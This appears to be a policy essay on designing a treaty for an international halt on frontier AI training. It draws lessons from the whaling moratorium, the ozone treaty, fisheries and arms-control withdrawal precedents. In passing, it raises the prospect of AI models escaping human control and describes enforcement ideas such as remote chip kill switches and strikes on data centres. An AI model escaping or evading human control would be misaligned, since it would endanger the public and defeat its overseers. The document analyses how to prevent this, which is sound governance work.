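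The new paragraph, 10(e), set every commercial catch limit at zero for the 1986 season "and thereafter". The Commission would assess the ban's effects by 1990 and "consider modification of this provision", including new catch limits (text reproduced in California Coastal Commission, 2010). But members could consider a change without making one. The paragraph doesn't specify what finding would justify new limits, who would make that finding or what action it would require.

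If members do nothing, the catch limit stays at zero. In 1998 they left the ban unchanged, so they only moved the dates in the tables forward a year, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* (1998).

### A formula for safe catches

After the 1982 vote, the Commission asked its Scientific Committee for a safer way to set catch limits. The work took more than eight years, according to an account on a United Nations website. The result, the Revised Management Procedure, needs only past catches and survey estimates of current whale numbers. A simple population model uses these data to estimate how large the stock was before whaling and how fast it can grow.

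Let P be the number of whales now, D the share of the original stock that remains, and μ a measure of how fast the stock can grow. The basic rule is

catch limit = 3μ(D − 0.54)P,

and the limit is zero if D is 0.54 or less. For a stock of 100,000 whales with μ at 0.02, the limit is 1,560 whales a year if the stock is at 80% of its original size, and 360 if it is at 60%. Because the data allow a range of values for P, D and μ, the procedure picks a limit somewhat below the middle of the range of results, so poorer data generally mean a lower limit. The scientists tested it on simulated whale populations over 100 years, including cases in which whalers had reported only half of their catch.

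Nobody can write a comparable formula for AI, because there is no equivalent of counting whales. But one feature of the whaling formula would transfer well. If eight years pass without a new survey, the catch limit falls by a fifth each year until it reaches zero. A training cap could likewise fall automatically unless inspectors had recently tested what the newest training methods could produce within the cap.

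The Scientific Committee recommended the procedure unanimously, but the Commission declined to adopt it at its 1993 meeting in Kyoto. The committee's chair, Philip Hammond, resigned, complaining that the Commission's members had treated the committee's advice with contempt. The Commission accepted the procedure a year later but has never used it to set a commercial catch limit.

### The inspection scheme that nobody finished

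Members had also decided, with good reason, that they needed a way to catch cheats. The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 1994-5* (1994) notes that the Soviet Union had significantly under-reported its catches, including many blue, humpback and right whales. Researchers later put the number of unreported whales at about 180,000. Even a cautious formula for setting catch limits fails if whalers ignore the limits and falsify the records it uses.

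The formula and the rules for enforcing it together became the Revised Management Scheme. In 1996 the International Whaling Commission listed three parts that members still had to agree on: inspectors and observers, a way to keep total catches within the limits, and writing the whole scheme into the Schedule. The Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (2000) shows that all three were still open.

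Adding the scheme to the Schedule takes a three-quarters majority, and so does replacing the zero catch limits. Just over a quarter of the voters could therefore prevent the condition for lifting the ban from being met, and could still keep the ban in place if it were met. Members argued about who would pay for observers and whether finishing the scheme should end the moratorium, and a government that opposed all whaling had little reason to settle these arguments.

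In 2002 Japan's resolution to speed up the talks failed by 19 votes to 16 (International Whaling Commission, *2002 Special Meeting*, 2002). By 2007 the talks had reached what the Commission's *Chronological Overview* calls an "impasse". The Commission's leaders then tried to bypass the scheme with a ten-year compromise under which the whaling countries would accept smaller, supervised hunts. Catch limits and international trade were the hardest points (International Whaling Commission, 2010), and the compromise collapsed at the 2010 meeting in Morocco.

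### Three votes for every vote against

Once the moratorium was in place, the three-quarters rule, which had protected the whalers, made the ban hard to lift. In June 2006 the moratorium's opponents won a declaration that it was "no longer necessary" by 33 votes to 32, as Scoop's *Japan seize majority at whaling commission* reported. The declaration did not affect catch limits. With 32 votes against, changing the limits would have taken 96 votes in favour, 63 more than the declaration received. Japan had lost four other substantive votes at the same meeting, according to the Taipei Times (2006).

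Both sides tried to change the result by bringing in new members. Any state can join, even a landlocked one. Mongolia and Mali joined in the early 2000s and generally supported Japan, while Austria, Slovakia and the Czech Republic supported the ban. Critics say anti-whaling campaigners paid the fees of some small states that joined before the 1982 vote. In 2001 a senior Japanese fisheries official, Masayuki Komatsu, told the Australian Broadcasting Corporation that Japan used promises of aid to win support. The Japanese government denied buying votes.

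Recruiting states is more effective for blocking a change than for passing one, because one new opponent cancels out three new supporters. In 1994 conservation-minded states created a whale sanctuary in the Southern Ocean by 23 votes to one. They have since failed repeatedly to create another in the South Atlantic, missing by a single vote in 2024 (Kämmerer 2026, *Blog zur IWC-Tagung 2026*). As a result, neither side can now pass much that the other opposes.

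An AI halt that gave every member one vote would lead to the same contest to recruit members, with far more money spent on it. The parties could make new members wait, say, five years before voting on whether to lift the halt. That would slow recruitment without turning countries away, although a wealthy state could still try to win over existing members.

### Whaling outside the ban

Japan made its last attempt from inside the Commission in 2018, at Florianópolis in Brazil. Its "Way Forward" package would have allowed commercial catches only from stocks that the Scientific Committee considered healthy, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Japan also wanted a simple majority to be enough for some changes to the Schedule, which would have helped supporters of new sanctuaries too. The package received 27 votes in favor and 41 against, with two abstentions. It needed 51 votes and would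 have failed even under a simple majority.

At the same meeting, members voted 40 to 27 for a declaration that whaling was no longer a necessary economic activity (Barnett, 2018, *IWC passes Brazil project to protect whales*). Japan left the Commission on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. Until then, it had hunted under research permits in the Antarctic and elsewhere, although the International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that its main Antarctic programme was not for scientific research. When Japan left, it ended its Antarctic hunt, and the pro-whaling side lost its most important voting member.

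Norway did not have to leave the Commission to resume commercial whaling in 1993, because it had objected to the moratorium in 1982 and so is not bound by the zero limits. Norwegian whalers caught 418 minke whales in 2026 from a quota of 1,641, according to Ekolist.cz's *Norští rybáři ulovili za letošní sezonu 418 plejtváků malých* (2026). Norway calculates its quotas with a less cautious version of the Commission's formula.

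Iceland, which had not objected in time, left the International Whaling Commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation exempting it from the moratorium in paragraph 10(e). In return, it promised not to allow commercial whaling before 2006, or after that while talks on the supervision scheme were making progress. The talks stalled, and Iceland resumed commercial whaling in October 2006. Its whalers had caught 80 fin whales from a quota of 150 by 9 September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Iceland to consider whaling ban, potentially leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026). The government plans to submit a bill in February that could ban the hunt.

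The Environmental Investigation Agency calculates in *End Commercial Whaling* (2024) that whalers from these three countries killed more than 44,000 whales between 1986 and August 2024. This averages a little over 1,100 a year, compared with nearly 70,000 a year in the 1960s. The moratorium did not cause the whole fall, since stocks and quotas had shrunk well before 1986. But the exemptions did not destroy the moratorium, probably because demand for whale meat is weak and each hunt affects only certain stocks. Exemptions would be more dangerous in an AI halt, because one exempt country could train a model that put everyone at risk.

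### Caution or a change of purpose

Supporters of the moratorium can say that it did what a pause should do. In 1982 scientists were unsure how many whales there were, and the old rules had let whalers drive one species after another towards extinction. The Soviet fraud came to light just as the new formula was ready. Resuming hunting based on the formula alone would have been reckless. Some whale populations have recovered since the ban began.

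The whaling countries reply that the other members changed the purpose of the ban after adopting it. The purpose of the 1946 convention is to conserve whales so that the whaling industry can develop in an orderly way, and it requires any change to catch limits to be based on scientific findings. The Scientific Committee had not advised that a ban on hunting every stock was necessary. When it later produced the method the Commission had asked for, members added further conditions and never completed them.

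Both accounts seem right, for different years. Caution was enough reason to keep the ban in 1994, but it explains much less of the 2018 vote, because by then some governments would have voted the same way whatever the scientists found. The British government, for example, opposes all whaling except limited subsistence hunting by indigenous communities (UK Government, *The International Whaling Commission*).

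The moratorium's wording still commits governments to a decision based on science, although they are entitled to change their minds about whaling and the International Court of Justice has described the convention as "an evolving instrument". Japan withdrew its objection to the ban in the 1980s, mainly under American pressure, and then spent three decades seeking a vote it was unlikely to win, whatever the evidence.

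### The Commission after Hobart

The Commission's 89 members met in Hobart, Australia, from 27 September to 2 October 2026. Antigua and Barbuda, supported by Palau, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia and Togo, proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that included a path back to commercial whaling. Kessler (2026), in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, reports that Grenada, which had not sponsored the resolution, withdrew it on the last day. OceanCare's *IWC70* attributes the withdrawal to heavy opposition and adds that Antigua and Barbuda then tried and failed to block the Commission's budget. The proposed South Atlantic sanctuary also failed again.

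Even if the resolution had passed, it would not have lifted the ban, because that requires a change to the Schedule. Support for lifting the ban has shrunk since 2006. In 2024, 37 members backed a resolution in favour of the moratorium and 12 opposed it, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*.

It is unclear whom some of the votes represent. *Whose Whales?* (Gilkes, 2026) reports that about two thirds of people in Antigua and Barbuda opposed commercial whaling in a June 2026 survey. The government has defended its position by citing its long relationship with Japan.

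### Who must act when the condition is met

An AI halt could easily repeat the mistake in paragraph 10(e). Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, for example, doesn't oblige anyone to act once the conditions they suggest are met. Researchers might solve the problem that governments had set them, as the whaling scientists did, and governments might then set them another.

A treaty could instead name the body that judges each condition and give it a deadline. If that body found the conditions met, the chair would have to put a specific increase in the cap to a vote within 90 days. States could still reject the increase, but the required majority could depend on the finding, so the experts' work would affect the vote even when governments disagreed.

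The earlier voting model shows roughly how far an expert finding should move the threshold. At R = 100, lifting needs 11 of 15 votes without a finding. If the experts are right 95% of the time and judge independently of the states, lifting should need 9 votes when they find resumption safe and 12 when they find it unsafe.

If the Commission had agreed in 1994 that a simple majority could set catch limits under the new formula, the 33 votes of 2006 might have been enough to do so. But opponents of whaling would have recruited harder if the vote had been binding, so the 33 votes might still have fallen short.

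The inspection scheme needs its own deadline. If states had not agreed on a scheme after three years, the inspectors' draft could take effect automatically, without lifting the halt. Opponents of resumption would then have to argue against resumption itself instead of prolonging a dispute over who pays for observers.

The parties should also state at the start any reasons for a halt that are unrelated to whether AI can be controlled. Some governments may want it to continue because they fear mass unemployment or don't want a few companies to become too powerful. If these are grounds for keeping the halt, its conditions should include them, so that countries can see them before deciding whether to join.

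## Majority changes that bind everyone and changes states can refuse

Norway could resume whaling because the whaling convention lets a member exempt itself from a change the others adopt. Under some other treaties, a large enough majority can change a limit, and the change is binding on every member. Both methods avoid the years that ratification can take, but they would affect a training cap very differently.

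### Adjusting the ozone limits

Drafters of an AI halt could copy the procedure for binding changes in the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. Expert panels assess the treaty's limits at least every four years, and the parties can then change how much of each ozone-depleting chemical countries may produce or use. Under Article 2(9), as it now stands, the secretariat circulates each proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting. The parties first seek consensus. If that fails, an adjustment needs two thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. It then binds every party, even those that voted against it, normally six months after the official notice.

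Suppose 150 parties vote, 100 of them developing countries. An adjustment needs 100 votes, but 25 of the 50 developed countries can stop it, and so can 50 of the developing ones.

The second test originally required the two thirds to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the restricted chemicals, according to the text in the Official Journal of the European Communities, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1988). Industrial countries used most of these chemicals, so a few of them could block any change. Developing countries had little weight under this test, and China and India would not join without help in switching to substitutes. At the 1990 meeting in London, the Finnish environment minister, Bärlund, described getting money and technology to developing countries as a major task, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties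 to the Montreal Protocol* (1990).

The London meeting created a fund for this purpose and adopted an amendment that replaced the consumption test with the two group majorities (British foreign ministry, FCDO 1993). A developing country that joined could still be bound by an adjustment it had opposed, but only if most other developing countries had voted for it.

The London meeting also shows how much faster adjustment can be than ratification. The parties adopted new limits on 29 June 1990, and these took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The new voting rule, which needed ratification, took effect only in August 1992.

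The parties have adopted adjustments at seven meetings, the latest in 2018, and nearly all of them tightened the limits. The 1987 text required countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by 1998–99. After several adjustments, developed countries had to cut CFC use by 75% from 1994 and end it from 1996, except for essential uses. In 2018 the parties loosened one limit slightly, allowing small amounts of HCFCs, which destroy less ozone, for purposes such as maintaining old fire-fighting equipment.

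This is weak evidence that the same rule would keep an AI halt strict, because Article 2(9) lets the same majority raise or lower a limit. The ozone limits kept falling mostly because few people wanted them to rise. Companies that had invested in substitutes had good reason to oppose the return of the old chemicals. AI companies have no comparable substitute for large training runs, and they would probably press harder for a higher cap each year.

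The parties also decided that some changes were too important for adjustment. In 1987 a two-thirds vote was enough to add a chemical to the treaty or remove one. The London amendment deleted that rule, so restricting HFCs in 2016 required an amendment that each state could decline to ratify. An AI halt would need a similar rule about which changes states can refuse. For example, a vote might change the cap for everyone, but restricting a new kind of research might require an amendment.

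### Copying the rule for a training cap

Under the Montreal grouping, neither the United States nor China would have a veto, because the United States would have one vote among the developed countries and China one among the developing countries. A treaty could instead put the states with frontier AI companies in one group and everyone else in the other. If the first group had only two members, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto.

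The 1987 consumption test would work badly if it were based on computing power. The United States has well over half of the world's AI compute, so it could veto every reduction in the cap.

Slowness is another problem. The parties adopted one set of adjustments on 7 December 1995, and most took effect on 5 August 1996 (United Nations, *Adoption of Adjustments*, 1996). With the six months' notice before the meeting, the process takes about 14 months. At the threefold annual improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a run at the old cap could by then achieve what would have taken 3.6 times as much computation when the change was proposed.

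The 1987 text was better on this point because it scheduled the 50% cut in advance, to take effect unless the parties voted to cancel it. Cancelling required two thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two thirds of total consumption. For an ordinary adjustment, the parties in favour had to represent only half of consumption, so stopping the cut was harder than tightening the limits further. An earlier negotiating draft, published by UNEP, would have required only half for cancellation too.

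This is a precedent for making limits harder to loosen than to tighten. But the parties replaced the 50% cut with deeper ones before it took effect, so they never tested the rule against governments that badly wanted to cancel the cut.

### Rules that bind unless a state opts out

By contrast, states can refuse changes to the International Health Regulations, which govern how countries report and respond to outbreaks. The World Health Assembly, where all WHO members meet, adopts changes for everyone, but a government can then reject them or enter a reservation to part of them.

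The Assembly agreed amendments on 1 June 2024, and WHO notified governments on 19 September. Governments that did nothing were treated as having accepted them. Most had ten months from the notification to refuse, according to an answer in the UK Parliament. A few had until 19 March 2026 because they had not accepted an earlier change that shortened the deadline (WHO, 2024).

The United States refused the changes on 18 July 2025, one day before its deadline. The health secretary and the secretary of state announced the rejection, objecting mainly on grounds of national sovereignty, in *Joint Statement by Secretary of Health and Human Services Robert F. Kennedy* (Kennedy and Rubio, 2025). The United States had proposed changes to the regulations in 2022, under a different president. Negotiators of an AI halt can't assume that a government will accept next year's cap just because it supported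 the process that produced it.

CITES, the 1973 treaty on trade in endangered species, also allows states to opt out. Two thirds of the parties voting can add a species to the list of those banned from commercial trade. After 90 days, the change binds every party that has not entered a reservation. When the parties banned the ivory trade in 1989, several southern African countries entered reservations. The reservations had little effect, because these countries could trade legally only with countries outside the ban, and Japan, a major buyer, had accepted it.

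A country that opted out of a lower training cap might need foreign chips, though it would not need a foreign buyer for its models. The parties could agree to stop selling chips to any state that objected to a reduction. The original Montreal Protocol put similar pressure on non-parties by requiring parties to ban imports of the restricted chemicals from them. A chip ban might deter most countries from objecting. It would deter China less, because China makes some of its own chips, and the United States hardly at all, because American companies design most of the best chips and already own huge numbers of them.

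### Making the objector explain itself

Letting states opt out of a fisheries body's decisions without giving a good reason has led to conflict. In 1995 the body for the Northwest Atlantic allotted the European Union 3,400 tonnes of Greenland halibut. The EU objected and set itself a quota of 18,630 tonnes. Canada then seized a Spanish trawler on the high seas.

The South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation (SPRFMO) has a stricter procedure. A member has 60 days to object and can argue only that a decision unjustifiably discriminates against it or conflicts with the organisation's convention or other relevant international law. It must also adopt an alternative measure equivalent in effect to the one it refuses. A panel of experts then examines the objection and the alternative.

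SPRFMO's list of members' objections, *Article 17*, has only three entries, all about jack mackerel. In 2013 Russia objected because the members had given it no share of a 360,000-tonne catch limit. The panel agreed that this was discriminatory, but said Russia could fish only if the total catch looked likely to stay below the limit, and had to stop once the catch reached it. Ecuador objected to its share in 2018 and lost on every point.

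In the third case, the members negotiated for five days over shares that were meant to last ten years. In February 2023 they voted 13 to three to raise the total catch limit by 20% but give Chile a larger share and three newcomers a share each, so Russia's percentage fell. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2023), only six members had been catching significant amounts of the fish, and three of them voted against the change. The ten other members that voted all supported it.

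The panel found that this hurried process had discriminated against Russia. Russia wanted its tonnage to rise by 20% along with the total, to about 35,450 tonnes. The members' decision gave it about 32,650. The panel recommended a ceiling of 33,974, which closed slightly less than half of that gap. The total limit remained binding on Russia throughout.

This works because a small change in one country's share need not increase the total catch. A training cap has no total to divide, so if one state may train at ten times the cap, others can't make that safe by training less, since a single model could be dangerous. A lower cap has no obvious alternative "equivalent in effect", except perhaps a complete ban on training large models.

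The procedure could still handle complaints that a halt burdens some states more than others. A government might argue that a reduced cap would force it to abandon a half-finished medical model, while its rivals had nothing similar under way. A panel could recommend compensation or shared access to another country's model, but not a higher cap. The reduced cap would have to apply while the panel worked, because the three fisheries panels took between 69 and 82 days from the objection to the findings, and a large cluster could train a frontier model in that time.

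### A chemical list and one objection

The Chemical Weapons Convention falls between a binding vote and a right to opt out. Its *Article XV Amendments* has a quick procedure for technical changes, including changes to the lists of chemicals that countries must declare and open to inspection. The executive council has 90 days to recommend for or against a proposal, and every party then has 90 days to object. The recommendation stands if nobody objects, but a single objection sends the proposal to the conference of all the parties, which can approve it by a two-thirds vote if it can't reach consensus. An approved change normally binds every party 180 days after official notice.

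An objector therefore can't block the change by itself and can't escape it. It can only make everyone else take a formal decision.

The parties first used the procedure to change the list of chemicals after the 2018 poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of chemicals to the most restricted list, and Russia proposed adding five. The council accepted the three countries' proposal on 14 January 2019 but rejected Russia's on 25 February. According to Arms Control Today, the treaty organisation's technical staff had found that four of Russia's five families met the guidelines but the fifth might not, and Russia had refused to remove it.

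On 9 April Russia objected to the first recommendation and Burundi objected to the second, according to the CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019). Sanders-Zakre's *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC* reports that Russia called the rival proposal scientifically substandard and suggested that the parties consider both "as a package". Russia later offered changes to the fifth family of chemicals in its own proposal. On 27 November the conference adopted both proposals together by consensus, and they took effect in June 2020.

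Russia delayed the first proposal by about eight months; without the objections, it could have taken effect around October 2019. Russia also got most of its own proposal adopted, apparently by holding out, and this made the list of banned chemicals longer. The delay did little harm because the convention already prohibited using any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether listed or not. Under an AI halt, an eight-month delay in lowering a training cap could matter a great deal, because training runs below the current cap would remain lawful until the lower cap took effect.

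This kind of delay is an advantage when the proposal is to raise a cap, because a cautious state could force a full debate and a vote without gaining a permanent veto. Adoption by silence would probably be rare anyway. If each of 150 parties independently had a 2% chance of objecting, the chance of at least one objection would be 95%.

### The outvoted state

The table applies each procedure to a change that has the required majority but that one state opposes.

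| Model | If the cap rises | If the cap falls |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Everyone may train up to the new cap | The new cap binds the opponent |
| Health regulations and CITES | The opponent can keep the old cap for itself | The opponent can keep training at the old cap |
| South Pacific fisheries | The opponent can keep a stricter limit | The opponent needs an alternative as safe as the reduction |
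| Chemical Weapons Convention | The opponent can force a vote of all parties | The opponent can delay the reduction by forcing a vote |

Refusing a higher cap gives a cautious state almost nothing. Suppose 149 countries accept an increase from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP and one objects. The objector's companies must stay at 10²⁴ while everyone else trains larger models. Its refusal does not protect it if one of those models escapes human control, and it falls behind if the models turn out to be safe and useful. It could have accepted the increase and still held its own companies to 10²⁴ through domestic law. The Montreal Protocol, for example, expressly allows its parties to adopt stricter measures than it requires (Article 2(11)).

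An objection clause could even leave the cautious state worse off than having no clause. Under the general law of treaties, its refusal might preserve the old cap for everyone. If the treaty instead lets objectors exempt only themselves, the other 149 states can go ahead with the change. The clause would therefore make the halt easier to end, even though it appears to protect each state's sovereignty.

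A state gains far more by refusing a lower cap. If the United States kept training at 10²⁴ while other countries moved to 10²³, the reduction would restrain everyone except the country with the most computing power. China would then have a strong reason to object too. A state with no chips could object without doing much harm, but it would have little reason to.

So a right to object seems wrong for changes to the cap, whether they raise or lower it. It would suit rules whose effects stay mostly within one country, such as how a government compensates its own chip owners.

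### Would different majorities work?

People who fear lifting the halt too early more than lifting it too late have a reason to make the cap easier to lower than to raise. In the voting model used earlier, with R at 100, raising the cap takes 11 "safe" votes out of 15. If the same R applies to keeping the present cap, keeping it also takes 11 "safe" votes, so five "unsafe" votes should be enough to lower it.

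Letting five states lower the cap would be impractical, because five or more would wrongly vote to do so about 48% of the time even if the present cap were safe. Requiring eight "unsafe" votes reduces this to 5% and still lowers the cap in 95% of the cases where it is too high. It also keeps the cap unchanged when eight to ten states think it is safe, because there are then too few votes to raise or lower it. Laboratories therefore don't face a new limit after every meeting.

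A lower R for reductions also seems reasonable because a mistaken reduction is easier to undo. In the model, if 11 votes can restore the old cap and each annual vote uses fresh evidence, restoring it takes about two years on average. But if five of the 15 states would vote to lower the cap whatever the evidence, they would need only three of the other ten to join them, and would win 62% of the time even when the cap was safe. The other ten could never raise it again on their own, because that would take 11 votes. Limiting the size of each reduction would not be enough, since the five could seek another one every year. The treaty would also need a floor below which a simple majority couldn't lower the cap.

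The leading powers might accept some version of this if each kept a veto over increases, so that neither could resume without the other. In return, they would give up the right to refuse reductions above the floor. I expect they would find that concession difficult, but the United States and China have both accepted binding adjustments under the Montreal Protocol, including some that cost their industries money.

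American law could also be an obstacle. In 2006 a US appeals court declined to enforce a decision by the Montreal parties about exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide. The court thought that treating such decisions as American law would raise serious doubts about whether the Constitution allows an international body to make law. The case didn't concern adjustments, but opponents of an AI halt would surely cite it if a foreign majority lowered the cap.

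Governments would also argue about what counts as loosening. A proposal might halve the cap while exempting a training method that the cap used to cover. Another might change how inspectors count low-precision arithmetic, which would allow larger models without changing the number in the treaty. If any part of a package lets someone train a more capable model than before, the whole package should need the higher majority. Otherwise, supporters of resumption could attach each loosening to a small reduction in the cap and pass both by simple majority.

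Many of these difficulties are smaller if the treaty includes the reductions from the start, as it did with the 50% cut in CFCs. Suppose the cap falls by a factor of three each year unless a large majority, including both leading powers, votes to cancel the next step. If methods improve at the estimated rate, this only keeps the capability achievable at the cap roughly constant, so no government loses anything it had when it signed. Legislatures would approve the whole schedule when they ratified the treaty, which should also ease the constitutional problem.

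But the schedule could not run for long. After five years, a cap that began at 10²⁴ FLOP would be about 4 × 10²¹, below the level at which the MIRI drafts require approval and monitoring. The 16 H100 chips that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep outside monitored facilities could exceed that cap in about six days at half speed. By then the parties would have to monitor much smaller clusters or rely mainly on restricting research that makes training more efficient.

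## Withdrawal as a one-state exit

A state that can't refuse a lower cap may still be able to leave the treaty, as Japan left the whaling commission after losing a vote. Withdrawal needs no majority and frees only the state that leaves. But if the United States or China left an AI halt and resumed training, the other would probably follow, and the halt would be over in practice without any vote to lift it.

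This risk can easily be larger than the risk from the voting rule. In the voting model used earlier, a council of 15 has a 5% chance of lifting an unsafe halt if that takes 8 votes and a 0.07% chance if it takes 11. Suppose the United States and China also each have a 5% chance of wrongly leaving. The chance that the halt ends too early, whether by vote or by withdrawal, is then 14.3% under the 8-vote rule and 9.8% under the 11-vote rule. Requiring unanimity in the council would barely reduce the 9.8%, but halving each country's chance of leaving would cut it to 5%.

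*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, which covers 1815 to 2014, finds that international organisations generally survive the withdrawal of a single member, although the risk of collapse rises with the share of members that leave. Many regional powers that left came back, often after reforms. But an AI halt could fail even if the organisation behind it survived, because the country that left could train the models the halt was meant to prevent.

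### Who decides what is extraordinary

Arms control treaties often have the same exit clause. Under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, either country could leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its supreme interests. The leaving state had to name the events, but nobody else had to agree that they were extraordinary. Helfer notes in *Terminating Treaties* that most treaties don't ask for a reason, so even this clause is stricter than usual.

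A government that wanted to leave an AI halt could easily cite an extraordinary event, such as a rumoured covert project, a more efficient training method, or a vote that kept the cap too low for some urgent medical or military purpose.

The notice period is the main restraint on withdrawal. It usually lasts six or twelve months, according to Helfer, and the leaving state must keep complying until the period ends. The state also remains responsible for any earlier breach, so it can't escape blame for a secret training run by withdrawing afterwards.

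Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, took a random sample of 142 agreements, most of them between two countries. Helfer reports that 60% of the sample (about 86 agreements) had an exit clause, but more than half of the security agreements had none. According to *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020), the agreements with exit clauses tended to have longer notice periods when the incentives to abandon them were stronger. By that pattern, an AI halt should have a long notice period.

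### If the treaty has no exit clause

A state might still be able to leave a treaty that had no withdrawal clause. Article 56 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* allows withdrawal from such a treaty only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. In either case, the state must give at least 12 months' notice.

The lawyers who drafted this rule disagreed about which treaties imply a right to leave. Helfer describes a list that one of them, Humphrey Waldock, proposed in 1963. It would have let states leave alliances and most trade treaties, but disarmament treaties would have continued indefinitely. The other drafters didn't accept the list, so the question is still open for a treaty like an AI halt. A halt resembles disarmament, which suggests that states may not leave it. But when North Korea tried to leave the UN's covenant on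 civil and political rights in 1997, the UN Human Rights Committee rejected the attempt partly because the covenant was not temporary. An AI halt is supposed to be temporary, and a government that wanted to leave would surely argue that this gives it the right to do so.

Article 62 lets a state leave after a fundamental change of circumstances if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Finke finds it hard to predict what would qualify but gives one likely case, in which a country outside the agreement gains a realistic chance to develop more advanced AI than the members. That case may not qualify, because anyone negotiating a halt would foresee it.

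Article 60 is more useful against cheating. If one party's serious breach, such as a secret frontier training run, radically changes every other party's position, any of the others may suspend the treaty for itself. So even without an exit clause, a state could respond to cheating by another member. It could not respond this way to a threat from a non-member, which would not have breached the treaty.

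### How states have used the clause

North Korea gave three months' notice in March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), while international inspectors were seeking access to two suspected nuclear sites. In June, after talks with the United States, it suspended the notice one day before it was due to take effect. The next year the United States agreed to arrange two power reactors and supplies of fuel oil, and North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme.

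That deal collapsed, and in January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving. It claimed it needed only the one remaining day of the 1993 notice. According to Finke, many other members still don't recognise the withdrawal. The dispute had little effect on what North Korea did. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and kept its weapons despite Security Council sanctions. An AI treaty should at least specify that a state which cancels its notice must serve a new full notice period if it later decides to leave.

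In December 2001 the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave the ABM Treaty, and it left in June 2002. It didn't accuse Russia of a breach. President George W. Bush argued that the Cold War was over and that the treaty was preventing the United States from building defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states. A day after the exit, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, an agreement not yet in force that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. The US withdrawal seems the closest precedent for a state leaving an AI halt, because the strongest party wanted a technology that the treaty restricted and cited a threat from countries outside the treaty.

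The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States accused Russia of deploying a forbidden missile, gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019 and left that August. Because the treaty had only two sides, the American exit ended it. Russia said it would not deploy such missiles first, but announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe that pledge.

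Five European countries left the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines within a few months of one another. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025), and left on 27 December. Finland left on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five blamed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Russia had never joined the convention, so here too the threat came from outside the treaty.

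The landmine convention has an unusual rule that limits withdrawal during war. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, but a state in an armed conflict at that point remains bound until the conflict ends, according to a notice from the United Nations (2025). The five countries could leave because they were at peace. Ukraine, which was at war, instead announced that it had "suspended" the convention for the duration of the war. Canada, the UN and legal experts say the convention doesn't allow this, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

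In an AI halt, the same rule would forbid a state from leaving when it might most want a military advantage. But a government that expected a war would have a reason to leave beforehand, and one already at war might do what Ukraine did.

### Twelve months or four

Both MIRI drafts use the extraordinary-events wording and require 12 months' notice. During that year, the leaving state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to train dangerous AI afterwards. It must hand over its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, or disable them permanently. After leaving, it remains subject to Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. These are meant as a last resort after measures such as sanctions.

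A state could thus leave the treaty but would still be barred from resuming AI development, which is probably why it would leave. Scher and colleagues designed it this way because they fear that if one country left to race, others would follow. But a government determined to resume would gain nothing by withdrawing formally and might simply break the treaty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to exit are hard to enforce, and that sanctions did not stop North Korea.

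The barriers to withdrawal are weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. A threat to bomb data centres might deter a small state, but few governments would risk it against two nuclear powers. In Scher and colleagues' version, the leaving state's chips would go to a place the executive council approves. If that approval needs consensus, either country could veto every proposed destination for its own chips until its notice period ended.

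Scher and colleagues mention some physical barriers to withdrawal that negotiators could add. American and Chinese officials could each install switches that would permanently shut off the other country's chip clusters. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Or the parties could put the largest data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement. These barriers would restrain a great power better than a legal clause, but a government would have to trust its rival not to use the switch in an unrelated crisis.

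A milder option comes from investment treaties. Helfer notes that many of them protect existing investments for 10, 15 or 20 years after the treaty ends. An AI halt agreement could similarly require a state to admit inspectors for some years after it left. The other states would then know what it was training, even if they couldn't stop it.

Finke recommends four months' notice, based on how fast companies build data centres. The aim is to give members time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a facility for them. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, but the fastest completed so far took about four. A member that gave notice when construction began would be free to train by the time the outsider was ready. Four months is at the 28th percentile of the notice periods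 in Koremenos and Nau's 86 agreements, so most require longer.

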